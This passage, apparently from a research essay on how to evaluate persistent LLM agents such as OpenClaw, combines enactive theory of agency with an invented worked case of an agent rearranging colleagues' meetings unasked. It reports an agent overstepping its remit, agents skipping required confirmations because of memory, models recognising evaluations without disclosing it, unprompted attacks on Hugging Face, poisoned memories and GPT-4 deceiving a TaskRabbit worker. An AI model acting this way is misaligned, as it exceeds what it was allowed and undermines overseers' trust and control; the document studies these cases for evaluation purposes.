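Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, as in Beer's account. The third allows the agent to change some of the conditions, p, at certain times. For example, the diver's muscles move the body from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls it down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so this asymmetry between agent and environment may depend partly on how the modeller writes the equations.

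All three conditions are necessary. The table shows how the paper applies them.

| Case | Individual? | Drives the interaction? | Follows its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively, where this helps it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
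| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts are about particular interactions, so the person with the tremor can still be an agent when reaching for a cup. The definition also doesn't require life. Tomczyk emphasizes this in *I Act Therefore I Live?* and uses the conditions to ask whether a person and a machine together can form an autonomous agent. The norms don't have to concern survival either. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a network of habits could maintain itself through behaviour, so software could qualify more easily than under a definition based on metabolism.

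### Language models under the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply these conditions to language models and conclude that the models fail the first two and mostly fail the third. They find it hard to say what the system is when assessing individuality. It could be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. None of these produces or maintains itself through the model's activity.

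On norms, they argue that the standard of success used in training, the loss function, comes from outside the model, and that training gives the outputs the structure of purposeful text without giving the model a purpose. Their evidence is that a model can often identify an error when asked about it but doesn't notice the error by itself. This evidence is out of date, because reasoning models often correct their own mistakes before answering. They could still reply that the model has learned what correction looks like and has nothing at stake in being right, but that reply no longer depends on what the model does.

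On the third condition, they call language models "fundamentally reactive" because a prompt starts the process and the model then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path, which they compare to something rolling downhill. They concede that a model whose output becomes its later input can partly escape this by reshaping the hill as it rolls. They also compare a language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and gets by with notes and photographs. This comparison suggests a problem for their view, because Leonard's notes do help him act. They would answer that Leonard is already a living person with concerns of his own.

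One objection is that a bacterium's norms also came from outside it, through evolution. If training disqualifies a model's goals, evolution should disqualify the bacterium's. Enactivists reply that the difference lies in the present, because a bacterium that handles its surroundings badly dies, whereas a model that gives a bad answer is unchanged. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what happens to a system after it fails. An owner who wants to know why an agent sent a message may not need to know whether sending the wrong one would harm the agent.

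### Enactive proposals from 2026

Several recent works try to bring these ideas closer to current AI. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) select four of them in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*: experience, the inseparability of perception and action, autonomy, and embodiment. They consider reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, closer to the enactive view than training on fixed data. An agent trained this way gathers its own experience and can judge a whole course of action by its results. But they think the agent falls short of full autonomy because someone else still defines its reward.

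Some of their claims are testable. They discuss a system that has learned the usual order of traffic lights and argue that it won't be able to handle a broken light. A closed-loop test can include a broken light and record what the system does. Vending-Bench 2 already includes a similar disruption, in which a model's supplier goes out of business.

The central concepts are harder to test, and Rafiee and Sutton say that their paper doesn't make them operational. They ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean looking after a battery, keeping hardware intact or preserving learned skills, and whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. Which systems pass a test depends on the answers. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger passes a test based on battery level, but it probably wouldn't satisfy anyone who takes the bacterium as the standard for self-maintenance.

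Johnson (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, presents the philosopher Michael Cannon as an enactive critic of AI evaluation, but Cannon's paper, *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, is about how to make AI treat the same things as relevant that people do. Cannon writes that "my concern ultimately is not one of critique". Cannon argues that common definitions of intelligence measure how well a system solves a problem and take the problem as given, so a system could solve the stated problem in a way nobody wants. Cannon's remedy is to make AI more like humans in its body and situation, so that it shares their sense of what matters.

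Johnson extends this argument to evaluation, which is sensible given how benchmarks treat useful actions missing from their answer keys. Johnson would follow a system over time, together with the people and institutions around it. For example, an evaluator would check how a mental health chatbot responds when a user's mood changes, as well as whether it gives approved replies.

This may not require giving up inputs and outputs, since a change in the user's mood is an input and the chatbot's change of tone is an output. Johnson's own World Values Benchmark is an input-output test with a more informative score. It compares the distribution of a model's answers to survey questions, given in several wordings, with people's answers in different countries. The thesis also reports that Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers when a question about family used "not important" instead of "unimportant".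 That is a good reason to vary the wording of a test, but an input-output test was needed to discover it. Some of Johnson's other questions, such as whether a system engages "meaningfully" with its environment, need clearly defined terms before two evaluators could expect to agree on the answer.

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, examine what happens to people who talk to language models. They call the models non-autonomous and argue that the human makes the exchange meaningful, even when it feels like a two-way conversation. This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on owners' reports, because an owner who wakes up to a friendly message may supply much of the intention they see in it.

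Cuffari and colleagues also maintain that "without human user engagement and prompting, these interactions don't take place". This is true of an ordinary chatbot. It is also true of agents on a heartbeat if it means only that a person has to set the agent up at some point, but we can infer little from that about who started a particular conversation. If it means that a person has to prompt each exchange, it is false of these agents, since Reef wrote to Jounes at midnight without any message from him. Cuffari and colleagues mention OpenClaw as a tool for carrying out a user's intentions, a description that fits most uses of OpenClaw better than it fits the midnight greeting.

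### Timers, notes and money

Persistent agents have features that the chatbots in these arguments lack, so each of the three conditions is worth applying to them separately.

A scheduled wake-up does not meet any of the conditions by itself. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which an internal module triggers the system, because the agent as a whole has to drive the interaction. The wake-up therefore fails even if an evaluator counts the timer as part of the agent. Their definition also suggests that anything that affects the network without depending on it belongs to the environment. OpenClaw's gateway keeps running whatever the model writes, so by this rule the gateway and its timer are outside the agent.

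A timer the agent sets for itself comes closer to the third condition. In the equations above, p could be the time until the next check and S the contents of the agent's files. The operator's limits of 15 minutes and four hours would be a part of Q that the agent can't change. By setting the timer, the agent alters the conditions of its own later interactions. But the full definition also requires such changes to help maintain the processes that make up the agent, and waking at nine to check a flight doesn't do that.

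The rule against internal modules may be too strict. Animals have reflexes and body clocks, which are also local mechanisms. Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of reflexes among their open questions. If a body clock can be part of how an animal acts, having a timer doesn't by itself disqualify an agent.

Self-written memory also strengthens the case on the third condition, as *Transforming Agency* concedes for models that take their own output as input. It could even strengthen the case on the first, if habits can form a self-maintaining network. Suppose an agent's notes include an instruction to reread them every evening and copy the useful ones into the next day's file. This routine resembles a habit because it survives only if the agent carries it out each evening. But a file on a disk normally lasts on its own, and the harness will start the agent whether or not the routine survives,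 so an enactivist would probably conclude that the agent has nothing at risk.

The strongest case is a hypothetical agent that earns fees by fixing software, uses them to rent its server and pay for the model, and shuts down if it runs out of money. Its earnings pay for the computing that produces them, so each would stop without the other. A low balance is bad for the agent's continuation, and the agent could respond by taking on more work. Its dependence on customers does not seem to rule it out, since a bacterium also depends on outside supplies of sugar. It is hard to see which condition of the 2009 definition this agent would clearly fail.

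An enactivist could answer that the model and the hardware continue to exist when the agent stops, and that anyone can restart it by paying the bill, which is not possible with a dead bacterium. They could also ask who gave the agent the goal of staying solvent. In Vending-Bench 2, unpaid fees can end a run, but the designers set the fees and told the model to make a profit, and bankruptcy has no effect on the model. These are good objections to calling the agent alive, but they are weaker against a definition that requires only that a system sustain itself.

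In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose building agents with a value that doesn't depend on an assigned task. This value, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. If an agent has four actions that reliably lead to four different results, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If its owner withdraws its permissions and every action produces the same error message, its empowerment is 0. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an artificial agent with a precarious existence could meet the enactive requirements by maximizing empowerment. A critic can still object that a designer chose to make the agent maximize it.

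An agent that protected its options and kept itself running would worry its owners. The enactive definition requires some form of self-maintenance for agency, while the tests for unassigned goals treat interfering with shutdown controls as a failure. An agent that doesn't meet the enactive conditions may still be unsafe. Nobody has shown that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were maintaining themselves, yet they chose the target without human instruction.

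### Questions for evidence and questions of definition

Evidence can settle most of the dynamical dispute. An evaluator can use the experiment with recorded inputs to check whether a behaviour depends on feedback, and can test a part both on its own and in the whole system to see whether it behaves the same way. The results may differ between agents. A mail-sorting agent might do the same thing in either kind of test, while a group of agents on a message board probably wouldn't. No experiment will show that the two-day rhythm belongs to one party, but an evaluator can describe exactly how it arises and what would stop it.

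Evidence can also bear on parts of the enactive dispute, once self-maintenance has been defined. To test whether the self-funding agent's activity sustains it, an evaluator could stop it from spending its earnings and see whether it shuts down. The evaluator could then remove any instruction about money, lower the balance and see whether the agent still changes its work to stay solvent. Barandiaran and colleagues would also want evidence about the mechanism, because they consider behaviour alone a weak basis for attributing agency. Much of that mechanism can be inspected in software. The researchers also hope for a definition precise enough to apply almost automatically to a system whose variables are unlabelled.

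But no behavioural result can show that something is an agent in the enactive sense if it fails the conditions. If a language-model agent spent a year choosing its own projects and pursuing them competently, an enactivist could accept the whole record and still deny that it had acted, mainly because of the meaning of "agent". Behaviour alone also doesn't distinguish the candidates in this dispute, and Moore's theorem limits what anyone can infer from a finite record about the machine that produced it.

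The definition still isn't arbitrary, because Barandiaran and colleagues defend it by how well it fits cases such as the diver and the tremor, and they are willing to revise it. Anyone who finds it obvious whether the self-funding agent is an agent has a reason to keep the definition or change it. An evaluator can avoid much of this argument by reporting what determined an action's timing, content and goal separately from whether the system maintains itself.

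## A worked evaluation of one persistent agent

The case in this section and all its numbers are invented. Marta leads a small team of architects. Her OpenClaw agent, a version from spring 2026, wakes every 30 minutes, day and night. It can read her email, the team's chat and the shared calendar, and it can send messages. Over two weeks it sent six messages that nobody had requested, on six different working days. One read, "Hi Ravi, I've moved your 9:30 with Lena to 14:00 so you both have a clear morning." Marta wasn't due at any of the six meetings. She wants to know whether she somehow caused the messages or the agent sent them on its own initiative.

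### Wording the question and listing the triggers

Before opening any files, the evaluator replaces "Did the agent do this on its own?" with three questions. Why did the agent send the messages when it did? Did anyone's request specify which meetings to move, or where to move them? What is the earliest text that contains the aim of keeping colleagues' mornings free, and who wrote it?

The evaluator also decides to count a day if the agent moves, or proposes moving, a meeting that doesn't involve Marta and that nobody has asked it to move. A program can check this from the calendar and the sent messages. Shah prefers fixed rules like this to a language model's judgement, which adds errors of its own. A day counts whether or not the move was helpful. *ConMem* (2026), a method for testing agents' memories, similarly separates whether a memory changed a response from whether the response was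 good.

Marta is asking about the agent she installed, so the evaluator counts the model, the harness and the memory files as the agent. Marta, her colleagues and their messages are outside the agent.

Next, the evaluator needs to find out what triggered the agent's run. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk to see what had changed. They found that scheduled jobs and their run histories have their own files, while session transcripts record messages and tool calls. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logger starts, so the evaluator should copy everything before restarting the agent. A heartbeat in the log doesn't prove that the timer fired, because a person or a script can also trigger one immediately with an OpenClaw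 command.

In Marta's case, all six messages came from ordinary half-hourly heartbeats. Nobody had used the command, and there were no scheduled jobs. The checklist's only entry was "Check email and chat for anything urgent."

### Four kinds of simulated day

Two things in the records might explain the messages. The agent's memory file contained the note "Team wants mornings free. Move meetings to the afternoon where possible." On Monday of the second week, Ravi posted in the team chat: "Three meetings before lunch again. I can't get anything done." The agent sent two of its six messages before this complaint, so the complaint can't explain those two.

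Marta's backup program saves the agent's folder every night. The evaluator restores the copy from just before the second Tuesday, connects it to a simulated calendar, mailbox and chat, and replays the day with the notes kept or removed and the complaint present or absent. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) uses the same two-by-two design to test whether language models leak more personal data because they are writing to another AI agent or because they are using a data format instead of ordinary text.

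Removing the notes takes more than deleting one file, because the agent can search all its memory files and OpenClaw may keep a separate search index of their contents. Old conversations can also affect what the agent does. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, then gave the agents high-stakes tasks in a new session. Without any memory of the chores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With their own notes, they did so in 35% to 81%, depending on the model and the type of task. With only a raw transcript of the chores, they did so in 10% to 60%. The evaluator therefore removes the notes, the old transcripts and the index, and puts unrelated notes of similar length in their place. A message from Ravi about the printer replaces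 his complaint.

A test like this can mislead if the evaluator keeps adjusting the simulated office until the agent moves a meeting, then removes the complaint and sees fewer moves. Some of that drop would have happened even with the complaint left in, because the evaluator stopped adjusting when the agent happened to be unusually active. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. They had to adjust their own test environments because the behaviour they were studying was so rare, but they tried each change on randomly chosen combinations of conditions. Marta's evaluator writes down the design beforehand and doesn't adjust it. The evaluator also excludes the original Tuesday from the count, having picked it knowing that the agent had acted.

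Each simulated day also gets its own mailbox and calendar, so that no copy of the agent can read what another has written. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) shows that copies no longer provide independent results once they interact. The evaluation uses 40 days for each of the four conditions, for a total of 160 runs and 7,680 wake-ups.

### Reading the results

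The table shows on how many simulated days the agent rearranged a colleague's meeting, with 95% intervals for the true rate.

| | Complaint present | Complaint absent |
|---|---|---|
| Notes kept | 22 of 40 (40% to 69%) | 12 of 40 (18% to 45%) |
| Notes removed | 10 of 40 (14% to 40%) | 0 of 40 (0% to about 7%) |

The upper limit for the last cell comes from the exact formula for zero observed events. The other intervals use Wilson's method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. The usual textbook formula would give the last cell an interval of 0% to 0%, but 40 days without an event don't prove that the agent never does this. In the paper's simulations, the textbook formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations.

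Keeping the notes raises the rate by 30 percentage points both with the complaint (95% interval 9 to 48 points) and without it (15 to 45). The complaint raises the rate by 25 points both with the notes (3 to 44) and without them (11 to 40). Both are therefore causes, but neither is necessary for the agent to act. If they worked independently, we would expect the agent to act on 1 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 47.5% of days with both, or 19 of 40, which is close to the 22 observed.

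This doesn't show that the two causes never reinforce each other. The estimate of that effect has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points in each direction, and the answer also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or odds. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to compare odds, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. With the complaint present, the notes multiply the odds of a message by 3.7. Without it, the odds go from zero to 12 in 28, so the multiplier is infinite. Reporting all four counts is safest.

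The evaluator treats each day as one observation because its 48 wake-ups share a conversation. Treating all 7,680 wake-ups as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are. Seeing no messages on days with neither cause present doesn't rule out a true rate of 7% a day, or about one message every two weeks, so the model may still occasionally rearrange meetings on such days.

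The agent may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. As a rough check, we can compare the simulation with what really happened. At the simulated rates, we would expect messages on about 1.5 of the five working days in the first week and 2.75 in the second. The real numbers were reasonably close, at two and four, but six messages are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

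### Who wrote the note, and from what

The two-by-two test removed all the agent's notes at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Reading the notes isn't a reliable way to find out. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that consults five memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address. The paper identifies the harmful memory by replaying the booking with one memory neutralised at a time.

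The note about mornings is the obvious possible cause. The transcript shows that the agent wrote it on the Friday before the first message, though nobody had asked it to take notes that day. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, before shortening a long conversation, silently prompts the agent to save lasting notes, and the transcript contains one of these prompts. Earlier in the same conversation, Marta had written, "I'd love to keep my mornings free for drawing." She was talking about her own mornings, but the agent's note was about the whole team.

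Marta's actual message is better evidence than the note, because a memory system can record something the user never said. In one case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject without accepting. The memory system stored the suggestion as the user's preference, and a model later cited it as one. The note may also have changed since it was written. Gruber and Hilgert point out that transcripts record the agent's edits to a file but not edits a person makes directly. The evaluator therefore compares the note with that night's backup, and the two match.

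The evaluator then runs another 40 days without the complaint, replacing the agent's note with Marta's exact words. The agent rearranges colleagues' meetings on 2 of those days, compared with 12 when it had its own version of the note. The drop of 25 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 41) indicates that the agent's broader wording caused much of the rearranging.

Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations in which a lesson from the original conversation applies, and sc(m) for the situations that the note covers. If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent overgeneralized when it wrote the note. Here sc(H) covers Marta's mornings and sc(m) covers everyone's. An agent can also overgeneralize when it reads a note, by acting in situations the note doesn't cover. That might explain the two remaining days, but two out of 40 is too close to zero to tell.

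Notes like this are common. Of 599 notes from the coding chores, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on a five-level scale. But broader notes did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions, which is another reason to test a note instead of just reading it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) identifies the same kind of mistake that Marta's agent made, applying a memory that is valid for its user to other people or to a shared decision.

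### The verdict

The evaluator tells Marta that the half-hourly timer determined when the agent could act. The agent largely determined the content, because it chose the meetings and the new times and wrote the messages without being asked. Its goal extended a remark Marta had made about her own mornings. Ravi's complaint made the messages more likely in the second week, but the evaluator can't tell whether the note, the complaint or both led to any one of that week's four messages.

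Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. These labels are useful for sorting a long log, but no single one fits this case, because the agent initiated the rearranging while the goal is closer to an interpretation of something Marta said.

No single finding would have been enough. The trigger log shows that a timer woke the agent, so from that alone Marta might have concluded that the messages were a scheduled task, although nothing on the schedule mentioned meetings. The transcript shows that the note came before the messages, but not that it had any effect. The 22 of 40 result shows only that the simulation reproduces the behaviour. The 0 of 40 result could have meant that the simulated calendar was broken, if the agent hadn't used the same calendar successfully in the other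 conditions. The comparison with and without notes shows that the notes mattered, but not that they came from a remark by Marta.

Several discoveries could still overturn parts of the verdict. If Marta had also written "keep everyone's mornings free" somewhere the agent could read it, the goal would be hers. If a script triggered heartbeats whenever somebody complained, the answer about timing would change, at least for the second week. If the agent eventually sent similar messages over many more quiet days with neither cause present, the model's general habits would explain more of its behavior.

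The test's biggest gap is that it can't show what the agent's standing instructions contributed, because they were the same in all four conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their test environments across more than 600,000 runs, and instructions to act independently, or not to, had some of the largest effects. If Marta's agent has a line such as "take initiative", the evaluator should remove it and repeat the test.

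Sometimes no saved state exists and the evaluator can only give odds. Scott Shambaugh did this for the agent MJ Rathbun, with no activity logs beyond its public actions on GitHub. His account on The Shamblog lists the odds of each possibility alongside the evidence for it, including details as small as the apostrophes, which were curly in the operator's post and straight in the agent's. Readers who weigh the evidence differently can adjust the odds.

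### Common errors in reporting

Calling a scheduled act "spontaneous" is probably the most common mistake. Nobody requested the messages from Marta's agent, but calling them spontaneous would leave out the timer and her remark. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise a study that reported spontaneous deception by an assistant at a fictional car company. The assistant had been asked to write positive comments about the company and did not mention this when auditors later asked about unethical requests, but it may not have considered the request unethical.

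Silence does not prove that an agent had nothing to say. In the version Marta uses, OpenClaw runs heartbeats but doesn't deliver their messages to outside chat apps unless the owner changes a setting. It also discards a reply of up to 300 characters if it begins or ends with the "nothing to report" marker, so an agent could write a short suggestion that its owner never sees. An agent may also be silent because it is following instructions. According to Nous Research, the heartbeat prompt in Hermes includes an instruction to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed.

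Reports often describe a striking action without the ordinary ones around it. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. A report on Marta's agent should therefore mention that it woke 672 times in the two weeks and include what people wrote to it.

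Evaluators can also easily leave out what people contributed. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to deceive a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

Finally, a report shouldn't treat evidence of a cause as evidence of a motive. The tests support the claim that the note and the complaint made the messages more likely, but they don't show that the agent cared about its colleagues' mornings.

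### What each method can establish

The table rates the methods by how well they explain a single action. "Show" means a method can usually settle the question if the records are complete, and "suggest" means it provides evidence but doesn't rule out serious alternatives. Benchmarks and other staged tests measure how an agent tends to behave, so at best they suggest why it did one specific thing. Tracing and replay work best together, because replay shows which text mattered and tracing shows who wrote it. Even together, they can't identify where in its training a model picked up a goal.

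| Method | Moment | Content | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactivity benchmark | Suggest | Suggest | Not reach |
| Closed-loop test | Suggest | Suggest | Not reach |
| Observation without a task | Suggest | Suggest | Suggest |
| Test for unassigned goals | Not reach | Suggest | Suggest |
| Timing of public posts | Suggest | Not reach | Not reach |
| Tracing through logs and files | Show | Suggest | Suggest |
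| Replay with one thing changed | Show | Show | Suggest |
| Measures of internal state | Suggest | Suggest | Not reach |
| Tracing and replay together | Show | Show | Show, if it came from a text |
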